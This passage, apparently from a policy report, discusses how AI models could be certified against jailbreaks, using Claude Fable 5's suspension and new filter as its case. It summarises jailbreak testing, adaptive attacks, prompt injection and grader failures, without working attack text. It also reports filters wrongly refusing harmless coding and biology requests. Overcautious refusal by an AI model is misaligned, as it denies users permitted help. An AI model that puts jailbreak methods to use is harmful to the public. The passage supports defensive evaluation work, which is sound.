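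By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The company also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's testers thought highly of the original safeguards, which had led to the shutdown.

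The new filter also stops more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Before the suspension, Fable 5's filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic has given no figure for the increase, but even a small one could affect many people. If 100 out of 10 million requests used the reported technique, a filter that blocked 99% of those and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the rest would stop 99 attempts and about 10,000 harmless requests. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that within days of the model's return, some users complained that it had got worse at coding and refused basic biology questions.

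How much the public gained from the filter is debatable. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which, according to Anthropic, could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. The filter may stop people from developing the technique into something worse, but it can't have done much to keep the capability in Amazon's report away from attackers.

### The same event under each set of rules

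The table compares what happened to Fable 5 with what would have happened if it had held a certificate or approval under each of the three regimes, adapted to AI.

| | June 2026 | Airworthiness directive | EUCC | US medical-device rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What triggers action** | Officials fear that foreign military intelligence could use the model | An unsafe condition that other products of the same design are likely to share | A flaw that probably breaks a claim in the certificate | A flaw that the manufacturer classes as an uncontrolled risk |
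| **Who decides** | The Commerce Secretary | The FAA, and only its Administrator for a grounding | The holder first, then the certification body | The manufacturer |
| **Deadline** | Immediate | 24 hours for the manufacturer to report; the directive sets the time for the correction | A report without undue delay; the time for a remedy depends on the flaw | 30 days to warn customers and plan, and 60 days to fix, if the manufacturer wants to avoid a formal report |
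| **Status meanwhile** | Offline for everyone | Design still approved, but illegal to operate without the required measures | Product usable; certificate possibly suspended for 42 days, or up to a year | Device in use, with interim protections |
| **What ends it** | A new letter from the Secretary | Doing the work that the directive orders | A decision to confirm, replace or withdraw the certificate | A validated fix that reaches users |

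Every user has access to the same model, so the flaw would affect the whole "fleet", but an aviation-style regulator would have found the risk as hard to calculate as it was for TCAS II. The FAA's formula also doesn't account for Anthropic's main argument, that an attacker who uses the jailbreak might have done the same damage with Opus 4.8. By contrast, someone who dies because a valve stuck would otherwise have lived. A version of the formula for AI would have to count only the additional harm.

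The regulator could also have ordered an interim limit much milder than a shutdown, such as requiring Anthropic to send all coding requests to Opus 4.8 until the new filter was ready. People could have kept using Fable 5 for other work. The order would have stated what was wrong and what Anthropic had to do about it. Still, a written order doesn't guarantee good judgement. The FAA let the 737 MAX fly for months with a flaw it expected to cause crashes, whereas the Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 about a day after Jassy's warning, when no harm had been publicly confirmed.

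Under the EUCC, the outcome would have depended on the wording of the certificate. The jailbreak would have contradicted a claim that the filters stop the model from finding software vulnerabilities, but not a claim that testers had found no universal jailbreak. In the first case, the fact that other models could do the same would not have helped Anthropic much, because attack potential does not measure what the attacker gains.

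The certification body could have suspended the certificate, and 18 days would have been well within the normal 42-day limit. Customers could have decided for themselves whether to keep using the model. That seems proportionate for this jailbreak, but a certification body cannot switch a product off, so suspension would have been far too weak for a jailbreak that actually gave Mythos-level help to anyone who asked. The new filter would also have made Fable 5 a changed product that needed re-evaluation, although an approved patch procedure would have let Anthropic deploy the filter immediately.

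Under the medical-device rules, Anthropic itself would have rated the flaw. Judging by its statement of 12 June, it would have classed the risk as controlled, so no 30-day or 60-day limit would have applied. If it had classed the risk as uncontrolled, it would have met both limits, since it told customers on the day of the order and announced a fix 18 days later. The model would probably have stayed online in either case.

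None of the three sets of rules would likely have kept Fable 5 from everyone for 18 days on the evidence now public. But each relies on an assumption that is true of valves, chips or pacemakers and may not be true of an AI model under attack.

### A fix that does not end the danger

An airworthiness directive works because the ordered correction removes the unsafe condition. A redesigned valve stays fixed, since nobody is trying to make it jam. Anthropic's filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report, but someone who wants the same result can look for another technique, to which the 99% figure doesn't apply. Anthropic expects people to find many minor jailbreaks of its models and some narrow harmful ones.

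If the unsafe condition is that somebody can get past the filters, no fix will end it, and a suspension that lasts until the condition ends will be permanent. Anthropic argued on 12 June that such a standard would halt all new releases by every leading developer. The company has an obvious interest in that argument, but Reddie also thinks nobody can build a useful model that can't be jailbroken.

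A directive for AI would therefore have to specify a condition that a developer can fix, such as one technique working on one version of a model. The regulator would need a new directive for the next technique. The FAA sometimes replaces its directives, but replacing them could become most of an AI regulator's work.

### Attacks that arrive faster than test results

Re-assessment under the Common Criteria assumes that attacks change slowly enough for laboratories to keep up. That assumption is often reasonable for smartcards, but the report about Fable 5 reached the White House two days after launch.

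If new jailbreaks appear at random, on average once every two weeks, and a laboratory takes eight weeks to re-test a model, the chance that none appears during the re-test is e^(−8/2), or about 2%. The laboratory's report will therefore almost certainly be out of date when it is published. If the re-test takes only three days, the chance that no new jailbreak appears rises to about 81%.

The assumption is more plausible for serious jailbreaks than for minor ones. Anthropic, government testers and private organisations had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic knew of none on 30 June. A laboratory might well be able to keep a claim about universal jailbreaks up to date, even if it could never keep up with every narrow jailbreak. The UK institute's early progress is a reason to doubt that this will last.

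### A developer that rates its own flaw

The medical-device rules rely on the manufacturer to rate flaws in its own product honestly and competently. Anthropic had incentives to rate this one as minor, because it had just released the model to the public and had confidentially filed to sell shares on the stock market.

Anthropic's rating still looks broadly right, but its first statement, on 12 June, was incomplete. It mentioned a few minor flaws that the model had identified, and the code demonstrating an exploit appeared only in the account of 30 June. Anthropic wrote the first statement within hours, when the government had given it only verbal evidence. A developer's first-day rating should count as provisional, even if the developer is sincere.

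The government was not a neutral judge either. Earlier in 2026 it had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. CAISI has the expertise to rate a jailbreak, but it belongs to the department that imposed the controls. The case lacked a body with access to the evidence, the skill to test it and no stake in the result.

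This case also differs from the pacemaker case because the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the model. A developer and its customers could therefore both be content with a slow patch while other people bear the risk.

### What is easier with a hosted model

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every user at once, which Abbott and Infineon could not do for pacemakers and chips already in use. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in an evening and bring it back with a new filter that no customer had to install. Customers who used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited slightly longer.

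Anthropic can also look for past attacks. Since the launch, it has kept all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks and other misuse. Fable 5 had been public for only three days when the order arrived, so the records should have covered every conversation with it. In principle, Anthropic could have searched them for the reported technique and checked whether a group linked to China had used it. Infineon has no comparable way to tell whether anyone has cloned a device with EUCLEAK.

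These advantages disappear once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because people can then run their own copies. Reddie notes that nobody can practically contain a model after that.

Central control also makes it easy to change a product without customers noticing. The Fable 5 that returned on 1 July had the same name as the version launched on 9 June, but it had a different filter and refused harmless requests more often. Anthropic announced this change, but a smaller one could go unnoticed. A buyer could not have known from a certificate that named only "Claude Fable 5" which version the testers had examined.

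## Writing an AI certificate so that a later jailbreak can be judged against it

A later discovery can prove a certificate's claim false only if the claim states which product resists what kind of misuse, and how hard an attacker has to try. If Claude Fable 5 had been certified only as "safe", nobody could have used the certificate to judge Amazon's report. Anthropic could have argued that a model is safe if it gives attackers nothing they can't get elsewhere, and officials could have replied that it is unsafe if anyone gets past its filters.

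### The parts of a testable claim

A testable certificate needs seven pieces of information. The table fills them in for the invented homework tutor that a pupil defeated in March.

| Part | Weak wording | Testable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The tutor | Version 2.0 |
| Safeguards switched on | Advanced protections | Refusal training and answer filter 1.3 |
| Access | Not stated | A pupil account on the school's website |
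| Type of harm | Cheating | Revealing the full solution to more than 5% of the exercises in the teacher's answer book |
| Attacker's effort | Determined users | Up to 40 hours by one person with no training in attacking AI models, who may use anything already published |
| Test date | Recently | 11 to 22 January |
| Methods tried | Extensive testing | 60 published techniques, listed in an annex, and 200 hours of free attempts by four testers |

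The weak wording amounts to "The tutor has advanced protections that stop determined users from cheating." If a pupil extracts every solution in the book, the maker can say the pupil was unusually determined. The testable claim is false if a pupil finds the trick in one afternoon, but it still holds if a professional needs three months to find it and tells nobody, or if a pupil gets only one solution.

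The test date and the methods tried show how much evidence supports the claim, but they should not limit what the claim covers. If the certification body claimed only that the tutor resists the 60 listed techniques, no new technique could contradict the certificate.

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, similarly recommends that developers turn a usage rule, such as a ban on using the model for cyberattacks, into a requirement that the safeguards must meet. Developers should also state which attackers they have in mind and any assumptions they make. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, wants these assumptions to cover the tools, skills and resources that an attack requires.

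A certificate has to state how much attacker effort it covers, because the chance of a successful jailbreak rises with the number of attempts. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the testing company Gray Swan, reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November 2026, the rate for help with chemical weapons was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Over 50 independent attempts, an attacker would have about a 95% chance of at least one success against Gemini 4 Neon and 51% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

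The safeguards are harder to specify than the model, because a developer may change them constantly. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that updates its model and filters every 24 hours using newly found jailbreaks. A certificate that covered only one version of the filter would be out of date the next day. The certification body would have to record the filter version in use on the test date and define which updates the certificate allows.

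The type of harm needs the most careful drafting. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity filters are for. They are meant to block "prohibited" uses, such as writing malware, and "high-risk dual use", such as developing exploits, which both attackers and professional testers do. They also block many low-risk requests as a safety margin. A certificate that covered only the first two categories would remain valid after a jailbreak that unlocked only those low-risk requests.

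Even this list would not have settled the argument about Amazon's report. Under it, finding vulnerabilities is high-risk only if other widely available models can't easily find them, so that part of the report would probably fall outside the claim. The code that showed how to exploit one vulnerability is harder to classify, because exploit development is on the list of things to block, yet Anthropic described the whole episode as routine defensive work. A certificate would need to define whether a simple demonstration counts as an exploit, preferably before anyone produces one.

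### Scoring the attacker's effort

A limit of 40 hours ignores the difference between 40 hours of a pupil's time and 40 hours of an expert's. The Common Criteria's attack-potential score combines time with four other factors. These are the point values in version 3.1 of the standard's evaluation methodology, from 2017:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to one day 0, one week 1, two weeks 2, one month 4, two months 7, three months 10, four months 13, five months 15, six months 17, longer 19 |
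| Expertise | Layperson 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts in different fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Access | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, custom-built 7, several kinds of custom-built equipment 9 |

The laboratory adds the points for the easiest attack that works. The higher the total, the stronger the attacker has to be, and the fewer certified levels the attack defeats:

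| Total | Attacker needed | AVA_VAN levels that the product fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | All five |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-basic | 3, 4 and 5 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | 4 and 5 |
| 20–24 | High | 5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond high | None |

Suppose an expert with published information and an ordinary laptop spends five days finding a jailbreak for a chatbot that anyone can use. The time scores one point and the expertise six. The other factors score zero, so the total is seven and the chatbot fails even the lowest level.

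That result is harsh for a product that resisted an expert for most of a week. The scale gives points if a product is hard to obtain or can only be broken with rare equipment, and a public chatbot earns neither. To pass level 5, it would have to resist a single expert for more than six months (19 points for time plus 6 for expertise, or 25). If the expert needed three months, the total would be 16, enough for level 3.

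A developer can raise the score by making access harder. If the developer checks users' identities and bans accounts that send suspicious requests, a laboratory might rate access as moderate, which adds four points. The five-day jailbreak would then score 11, and the chatbot would pass levels 1 and 2. A certification body could also keep the five factors and set different point values for AI models, as evaluators have done for smartcards.

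Smartcard evaluators also score an attack in two stages and add the scores. "Identification" is the effort of finding the attack and making it work for the first time. "Exploitation" is the effort of repeating it on another card with the finder's instructions. One attack might take months to develop and then minutes per card. Another might take just as long to develop but need a further week in a laboratory for every stolen card, which makes it much less useful to a criminal.

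A jailbreak can be much harder to find than to use. An expert may need three months to find one, which scores 16. If the expert posts it online, a layperson can paste it into the chatbot the same day, which scores zero. A certification body that recorded only the first score could keep listing the chatbot at level 3 while laypeople were using the jailbreak.

It should therefore record both figures and judge the jailbreak again if the jailbreak becomes public. The claim about the tutor allows for this by letting the attacker use anything already published. The claim remains true while the professional's method is secret, but becomes false if the professional publishes the method, because a pupil then needs a few minutes instead of three months to jailbreak the tutor.

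### From a report to a decision

When somebody reports a jailbreak, the certification body has to check whether it works, whether the certificate covers it and how much harm it adds. An AI certifier needs to combine the FDA's method for medical devices, which concentrates on the harm, with the EUCC's focus on the certified claim.

The first step is to try to reproduce the jailbreak on the certified version, with the same safeguards and kind of account. An AI model can answer the same request differently each time, so a few failed attempts are weak evidence that the jailbreak doesn't work. If a jailbreak works one time in ten, a tester needs 29 independent attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. A specialist should also check the answers, because an answer can look dangerous but be wrong.

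The certification body should next check whether the result is in scope. A method that works only on a teacher's account does not contradict a claim about pupil accounts. Anthropic excludes techniques that make Claude reveal its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, because it does not consider them a cybersecurity risk and publishes those instructions itself. An out-of-scope report can still describe something dangerous, so the certification body should pass reports on to the developer whether or not they are in scope.

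To rate the added harm, the certification body then finds out what an attacker could already do without the jailbreak. Anthropic did this in June by giving Amazon's findings to weaker models. Only the added harm shows how urgent the problem is, since fixing a jailbreak that reveals what any search engine would find can wait.

Last, the certification body decides whether the claim is false. The added harm should not influence this decision unless the claim mentions added harm. A jailbreak can contradict the certificate without helping anyone, as the exploit code in Amazon's report might have done. The certification body then has to correct the certificate but need not hurry to restrict the model. A jailbreak can also be very dangerous without contradicting the certificate, for instance if a foreign intelligence agency finds it with far more effort than the certificate assumes. The certificate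 can then stand, but someone has to act immediately.

### A common scale for severity

In June 2026 developers had no agreed standard for rating the harm from a jailbreak. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, arguing that governments also lacked a standard for when to step in. Anthropic had published a draft by 3 July, when *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) described it.

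The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone who knows it can turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker can obtain it. The last two criteria resemble the distinction smartcard evaluators make between repeating an attack and finding it.

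The assessors add the four scores to get a provisional level. They may raise it, for example if no fix will be ready soon, but they may not lower it. If the jailbreak lets an attacker do no more than existing tools already allow, they stop and rate it CJS-0, however easy it is to use.

By December 2026 the industry still had no finished scale. In November the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which rates what a jailbreak unlocks, how broad that capability is, and how easy the technique is to use and discover (Kumari, in *Explained*). The framework scores each factor from zero to three. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum was accepting comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime. Tom's Hardware calls the two documents strikingly similar but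 could not confirm that Anthropic had helped to write the Forum's.

Both scales measure a jailbreak against what attackers can get elsewhere, and that baseline changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell that month would have rated well above zero, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate zero today, even though the model does the same thing, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

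The baseline can also move when another company releases a model with weak safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI that can build complete cyberattacks on its own. In their simulations, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu AI. If their results are right, some jailbreaks of Fable 5 would have received a lower rating in October than in August, even though nobody had fixed them.

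A lower rating makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but it would be a poor basis for a certificate. If the claim were "no jailbreak of this model rates above CJS-1", a competitor's careless release could lower a jailbreak's rating and make a false claim true again, and every developer could point to the others as a reason to do less. A certificate should therefore define the prohibited behaviour directly and give any severity rating with its date and the tools used for comparison. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) had already called the choice of baseline an open question.

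0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI, scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10 without using a baseline. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives 40% of the weight to how many developers and models a jailbreak affects, and the rest to how flexible it is and how dangerous the answers are. A technique that works on every company's model therefore gets a high score for reach. The same technique might score low for added capability on Anthropic's scale, because an attacker blocked by one model could use another. 0DIN's score suits someone warning the whole industry, while Anthropic's is more useful to a developer deciding what to fix first.

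### Who should do the rating

A good scale can still give bad results if the developer applies it to its own product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, object that developers grade reports by criteria that researchers often can't see, and that a top rating at one company may mean little at another. Developers like to advertise that their models survived outside testing, which gives them a reason to play down successful attacks. Fear of lawsuits gives them another, since a written record of a known danger could help someone prove negligence.

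The two researchers speak partly from experience. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, with evidence that it had produced detailed help with a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers before release. He says companies dispute even FAR.AI's severity ratings and set their own timetables for fixes. FAR.AI could gain work from more outside testing, but the companies' conflict of interest is still real.

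They welcome Anthropic's scale and want other developers to help extend it to other dangers. They want each developer to publish its criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. If a developer overruled the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics. They also propose that, in the longer term, an independent clearinghouse receive reports, rate them and inform every affected developer at once.

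Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* criticises Anthropic's role in drafting the scale. A developer helping to draft the scale is less worrying than a developer rating its own flaws, because anyone can read and dispute a published scale, but outsiders can't check a rating if the developer keeps the evidence private. For a certified model, the certification body should rate the jailbreak itself and treat the developer's rating as one piece of evidence.

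### Safety cases that state when a claim lapses

The AI Security Institute's guidance asks developers to state the requirement, describe their safeguards, gather evidence that these work, plan regular re-assessments and justify why all this is enough. Under the guidance, outsiders should gather some of the evidence or review it. Unlike a conventional certificate, the justification has to cover the future as well as the day of the test.

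Such a justification is called a safety case. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. A developer can argue that its model is not capable enough to help with serious harm. Once the model is capable enough, the developer has to argue that the safeguards keep the danger under control, and a new jailbreak threatens only this second argument.

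Clymer and his co-authors, some of whom work at the AI Security Institute, wrote an example of the second kind. Their claim is that an AI assistant does not raise the expected harm from misuse above a chosen threshold. They limit the claim to misuse by novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

The hypothetical developer pays skilled testers to get a set of harmful requests past the safeguards, and records how long they need. It then estimates the expected harm per year:

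*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for an attacker who spends time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to spend. The developer calculates *R* for a world with the safeguarded assistant and for one without any assistant. The difference is the harm the assistant adds. Safeguards reduce this harm by making attacks take longer, so more attackers give up.

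Suppose ten people a year attempt some serious harm. With an unguarded assistant the work takes 20 days, half of them persist that long, and one in ten of those succeeds, which makes 0.5 successes a year. Safeguards add 60 days, and only 5% of attackers persist for 80 days, so successes fall to 0.05 a year. If there would be 0.02 successes a year without any assistant, the safeguarded assistant adds 0.03. If somebody then publishes a universal jailbreak that removes the extra 60 days, the assistant adds 0.48 successes a year, 16 times as many as before. If the certificate's threshold was 0.1 added successes a year, its claim is about to fail.

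The safety claim still holds for a time after a universal jailbreak appears, because each attacker needs time to do the work. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk crossed the threshold three months after the jailbreak appeared. The developer in the simulation keeps testing after release and promises to correct the problem within one month of seeing the risk approach the threshold, by restricting access if necessary. The claim depends on that promise, so a developer that misses the deadline can no longer rely on the claim, even if nobody has caused harm.

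A certificate could adopt this condition directly. Anyone relying on it would then know that a new jailbreak gives the developer a limited time to respond, and what the developer has to do in that time. The example also lists the other assumptions the claim depends on, such as that the testers are more skilled than the novices they stand in for and own no shares in the company.

The numbers are much less reliable than the structure of the argument. The paper calls its calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and describes the one-month period as arbitrary. Nobody has good data on how many people would attempt such a harm or how long they would persist. The method also works badly when an attacker needs only a few answers or can act within days, because the developer would be too slow to respond. A certificate covering that kind of danger could not rely on the one-month grace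 period and would have to state that the safeguards withstand attacks.

### Does a narrow claim protect anyone?

Each part of a testable claim also limits what the certificate covers. A developer could choose a type of harm that is easy to prevent, an incompetent attacker and an access tier that few people use, and obtain a certificate that is accurate but almost useless. Many buyers would see only that the model was certified.

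Claims can mislead even when nobody intends them to. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, but a buyer could have taken the model's clean result on FAR.AI's leaderboard to mean that nobody could jailbreak it.

Attackers can also switch to a less protected model. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with more than $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A certificate for either of the stronger models would do little to protect people from an attacker who used Grok instead.

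A broad claim would not protect these people any better, and it would be harder to prove wrong. A narrow claim makes its exclusions visible, so a buyer can reject a certificate that excludes the most likely attackers, and a competitor can offer one that covers them. This helps a bank more than a parent choosing a homework tutor, because the parent won't read the exclusions. The certification body should therefore set a minimum scope for each kind of product, rather than let developers choose their own, and print the main exclusions next to the claim.

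A common minimum standard would also make certificates comparable. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models, and its first principle is comparability between companies. FAR.AI has published a minimum standard based on attacks that are already public and that some developers already withstand, but warns that a model that passes is not necessarily secure.

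None of this stops an attacker from switching to an uncertified model. A school can use a certificate to check whether its AI tutor resists jailbreak attempts by its pupils, which is what the school needs to know. Protecting the public from the weakest model on the market would take a requirement that covers every developer, including those that would never apply for a certificate.

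## Fixing a safeguard and re-testing it without a full new evaluation

Once a jailbreak has disproved the certified claim, the developer must repair the safeguard and the certification body must check whether the claim is true again. Repeating the whole evaluation would give the best answer, but the invented homework tutor's evaluation took nearly two weeks and 200 hours of open-ended attempts by testers, and pupils could find another trick before a second evaluation ended. A shorter re-test concentrates on what the repair changed. It can show fairly reliably that a known attack no longer works and that honest users can still use the product, but it gives much weaker evidence about whether the safeguard would stop an attacker who studies the repair and looks for a way round it.

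### Restricting the product, then repairing it

The developer should first restrict the product to limit harm until a repair is ready. The tutor's maker, for example, could block all questions about exercises in the teacher's answer book but still let pupils ask for general explanations. The restriction should be easy to reverse, because the maker may have to impose it before anyone knows how serious the jailbreak is.

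The developer then adds a filter, replaces one or retrains the model. An added filter is the easiest change to check. If the tutor withholds an answer whenever either filter flags it, it still withholds everything the old filter caught, so the change can only make it stricter. If the developer replaces the old filter with a retrained one, the new filter may miss something the old one caught. Retraining the model is riskier because it can change the tutor's response to any prompt, including attacks that used to fail.

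Filter repairs can be quick. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company can build a new filter in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one to two hours, although putting it into service sometimes takes days. Adjusting a filter often takes one to ten days in total. If an attack exposes a more fundamental weakness, a new kind of defence can take weeks or months.

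Even with repairs this fast, Anthropic expected that effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available up to 10–20% of the time. If each repair had to wait for a month-long re-test before reaching users, that share would be much larger.

### The four tests

| Test | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The reported attack | The repair stops the technique that somebody reported | Whether a slightly different version gets through |
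| Variants of it | The repair covers the weakness and not just one wording | Whether an attacker who knows about the repair can get round it |
| All earlier attacks | The repair has not reopened an old hole | Whether a new kind of attack works |
| Harmless requests | Honest users can still get help | How well the product resists attackers |

A developer can pass the first test without fixing much. The *AI Security Leaderboard* mostly adapted public techniques instead of copying them, because developers patch the exact wording of popular attacks, but the underlying idea often still works.

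The certification body should write its own test variants of the reported jailbreak and keep them from the developer. Developers often train a repaired filter on machine-generated variations of that jailbreak. If the test variants came from the same source, the filter would already have been trained on very similar prompts and would score better than it should.

Running the earlier attacks again shows whether the new version is at least as good as the old one. In 2025 Anthropic did this with successful attacks from its bounty programme, and the new filter blocked 98.3% of them, compared with 93.1% for its predecessor. If the re-test covers several areas of misuse, it can also show that an improvement is limited to one of them. Among the leaderboard's expert-designed attacks, ten universal jailbreaks for biology worked on Grok 4.3 and none worked on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, at least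 as many worked on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3.

The harmless requests should include some that are close to the forbidden subject. When Anthropic retrained a filter on new jailbreaks, the share of difficult biology questions that it wrongly flagged rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Most people never ask such questions, so the average rate of wrongly flagged requests across all users might barely change while biologists find the product noticeably worse.

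Testers also have to decide whether each attack succeeded, and they usually use another AI model to do this. On 600 answers that people had also judged, the leaderboard's automated grader missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 attacks get past a repaired safeguard. At the same error rates, the grader would report about 30 successes, of which only about eight would be real, and it would miss the other two real ones. A person should therefore read every answer that the grader flags and a sample of the rest.

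Graders can also refuse to assess an answer. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the grading model refused 240 of 8,003 answers, apparently because of their content. Counting those refusals as blocked attacks would have made each defence look seven to nine percentage points better than it was.

Finally, the certification body has to test the version that customers use. The UK's AI Security Institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify the final version because of a configuration problem. The updates may have worked, but a certification body in that position would have no grounds to restore a certificate.

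A closer arrangement worked better the year before. From May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, the institute attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked them again. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI dealt with more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. That pace would suit re-tests, but a certification body that helps design a repair is less independent when it judges the result.

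### What a 99% block rate means

Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but an attacker who keeps trying may still get through. If a filter blocks exactly 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 63% (1 − 0.99^100) after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. A simple program could make 300 attempts in an afternoon.

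If testers re-test a fixed safeguard with 300 independent attempts to break it and all of them fail, they can be about 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 attempts, all of them failures.

Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, so a calculation that assumes they are can overstate or understate an attacker's chance of success. For example, the 1% might come from a filter that always catches 99 kinds of harmful request and never catches the hundredth. Repeated attempts would then never help an attacker who wants one of the 99, but one who wants the hundredth would succeed on the first try. The certification body should therefore publish the worst result for any kind of request as well as the average.

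Attackers also learn from their failures. Anthropic ran a public challenge in which people tried to get answers to eight harmful questions. Testers who succeeded on the sixth question did so by changing their approach over at least 40 rounds of feedback from a grader that scored their answers. A real attacker would not have that help.

The developer can respond by limiting the number of attempts. If it closes an account after 20 attempts, the chance of success per account falls to about 18%. That helps only if opening another account is difficult.

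### The cost of wrongful refusals

A stricter filter usually stops more harmless requests too. If wrongful refusals rise from 0.1% to 0.5% of 10 million harmless requests a day, the filter wrongly stops 50,000 requests a day instead of 10,000.

A small test could easily miss this increase. With 1,000 harmless requests, testers would expect one refusal before the repair and five after it, a difference that could be due to chance. With 10,000 requests, they would expect 10 and 50, and chance would be a much less likely explanation.

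Whether the extra refusals are worthwhile depends on what the filter prevents. Few people would object to 40,000 a day if they stopped someone from making a chemical weapon, but that many would be hard to justify for blocking a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new, which may be what happened with Fable 5.

Developers can sometimes reduce refusals without weakening protection. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a January 2026 paper from Anthropic, describes a filter system that flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, down from 0.38% for the original system.

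When a developer loosens a filter, re-testing should focus on whether more harmful requests get through. Fable 5 originally blocked almost all questions about biology. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules with advice from internal and external experts, retrained it, and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. The company doesn't say how many harmful requests now get through, the figure a certification body would need most.

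### How long repairs last

Early evidence was encouraging. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a developer could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing one example. They used six attack strategies against three models, each protected by an input filter. For each strategy, they had another AI model write up to 1,000 similar attacks and trained the filter on them.

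The best method reduced the success rate of the same kinds of attack by 99.6%, and of unseen variants by 93.6%, with only a small rise in wrongful refusals. Most of the benefit came from the generated examples. When the researchers repeated the one jailbreak they had seen, 12% of attacks still succeeded, against about 1.3% with the full set.

Anthropic later tried the method on about 16,000 prompts from people who had attacked its filters. It trained a filter on variations of the earlier half, and the attack success rate on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. This test is more realistic because the later attacks came from people, not from a list of strategies. But those people were attacking the old filter, and neither experiment shows how attackers would respond to the new one. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know about the method might design attacks to exploit it.

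In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against that kind of attacker, using methods that adjusted to each defence's responses. Several of the researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads for somebody else.

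The original evaluations of most of the defences reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. One model, trained to resist hidden instructions, had let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks but 96% of the adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks on four separate filters succeeded at rates from 71% to over 90%. The team also held a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of tasks, the participants together succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases.

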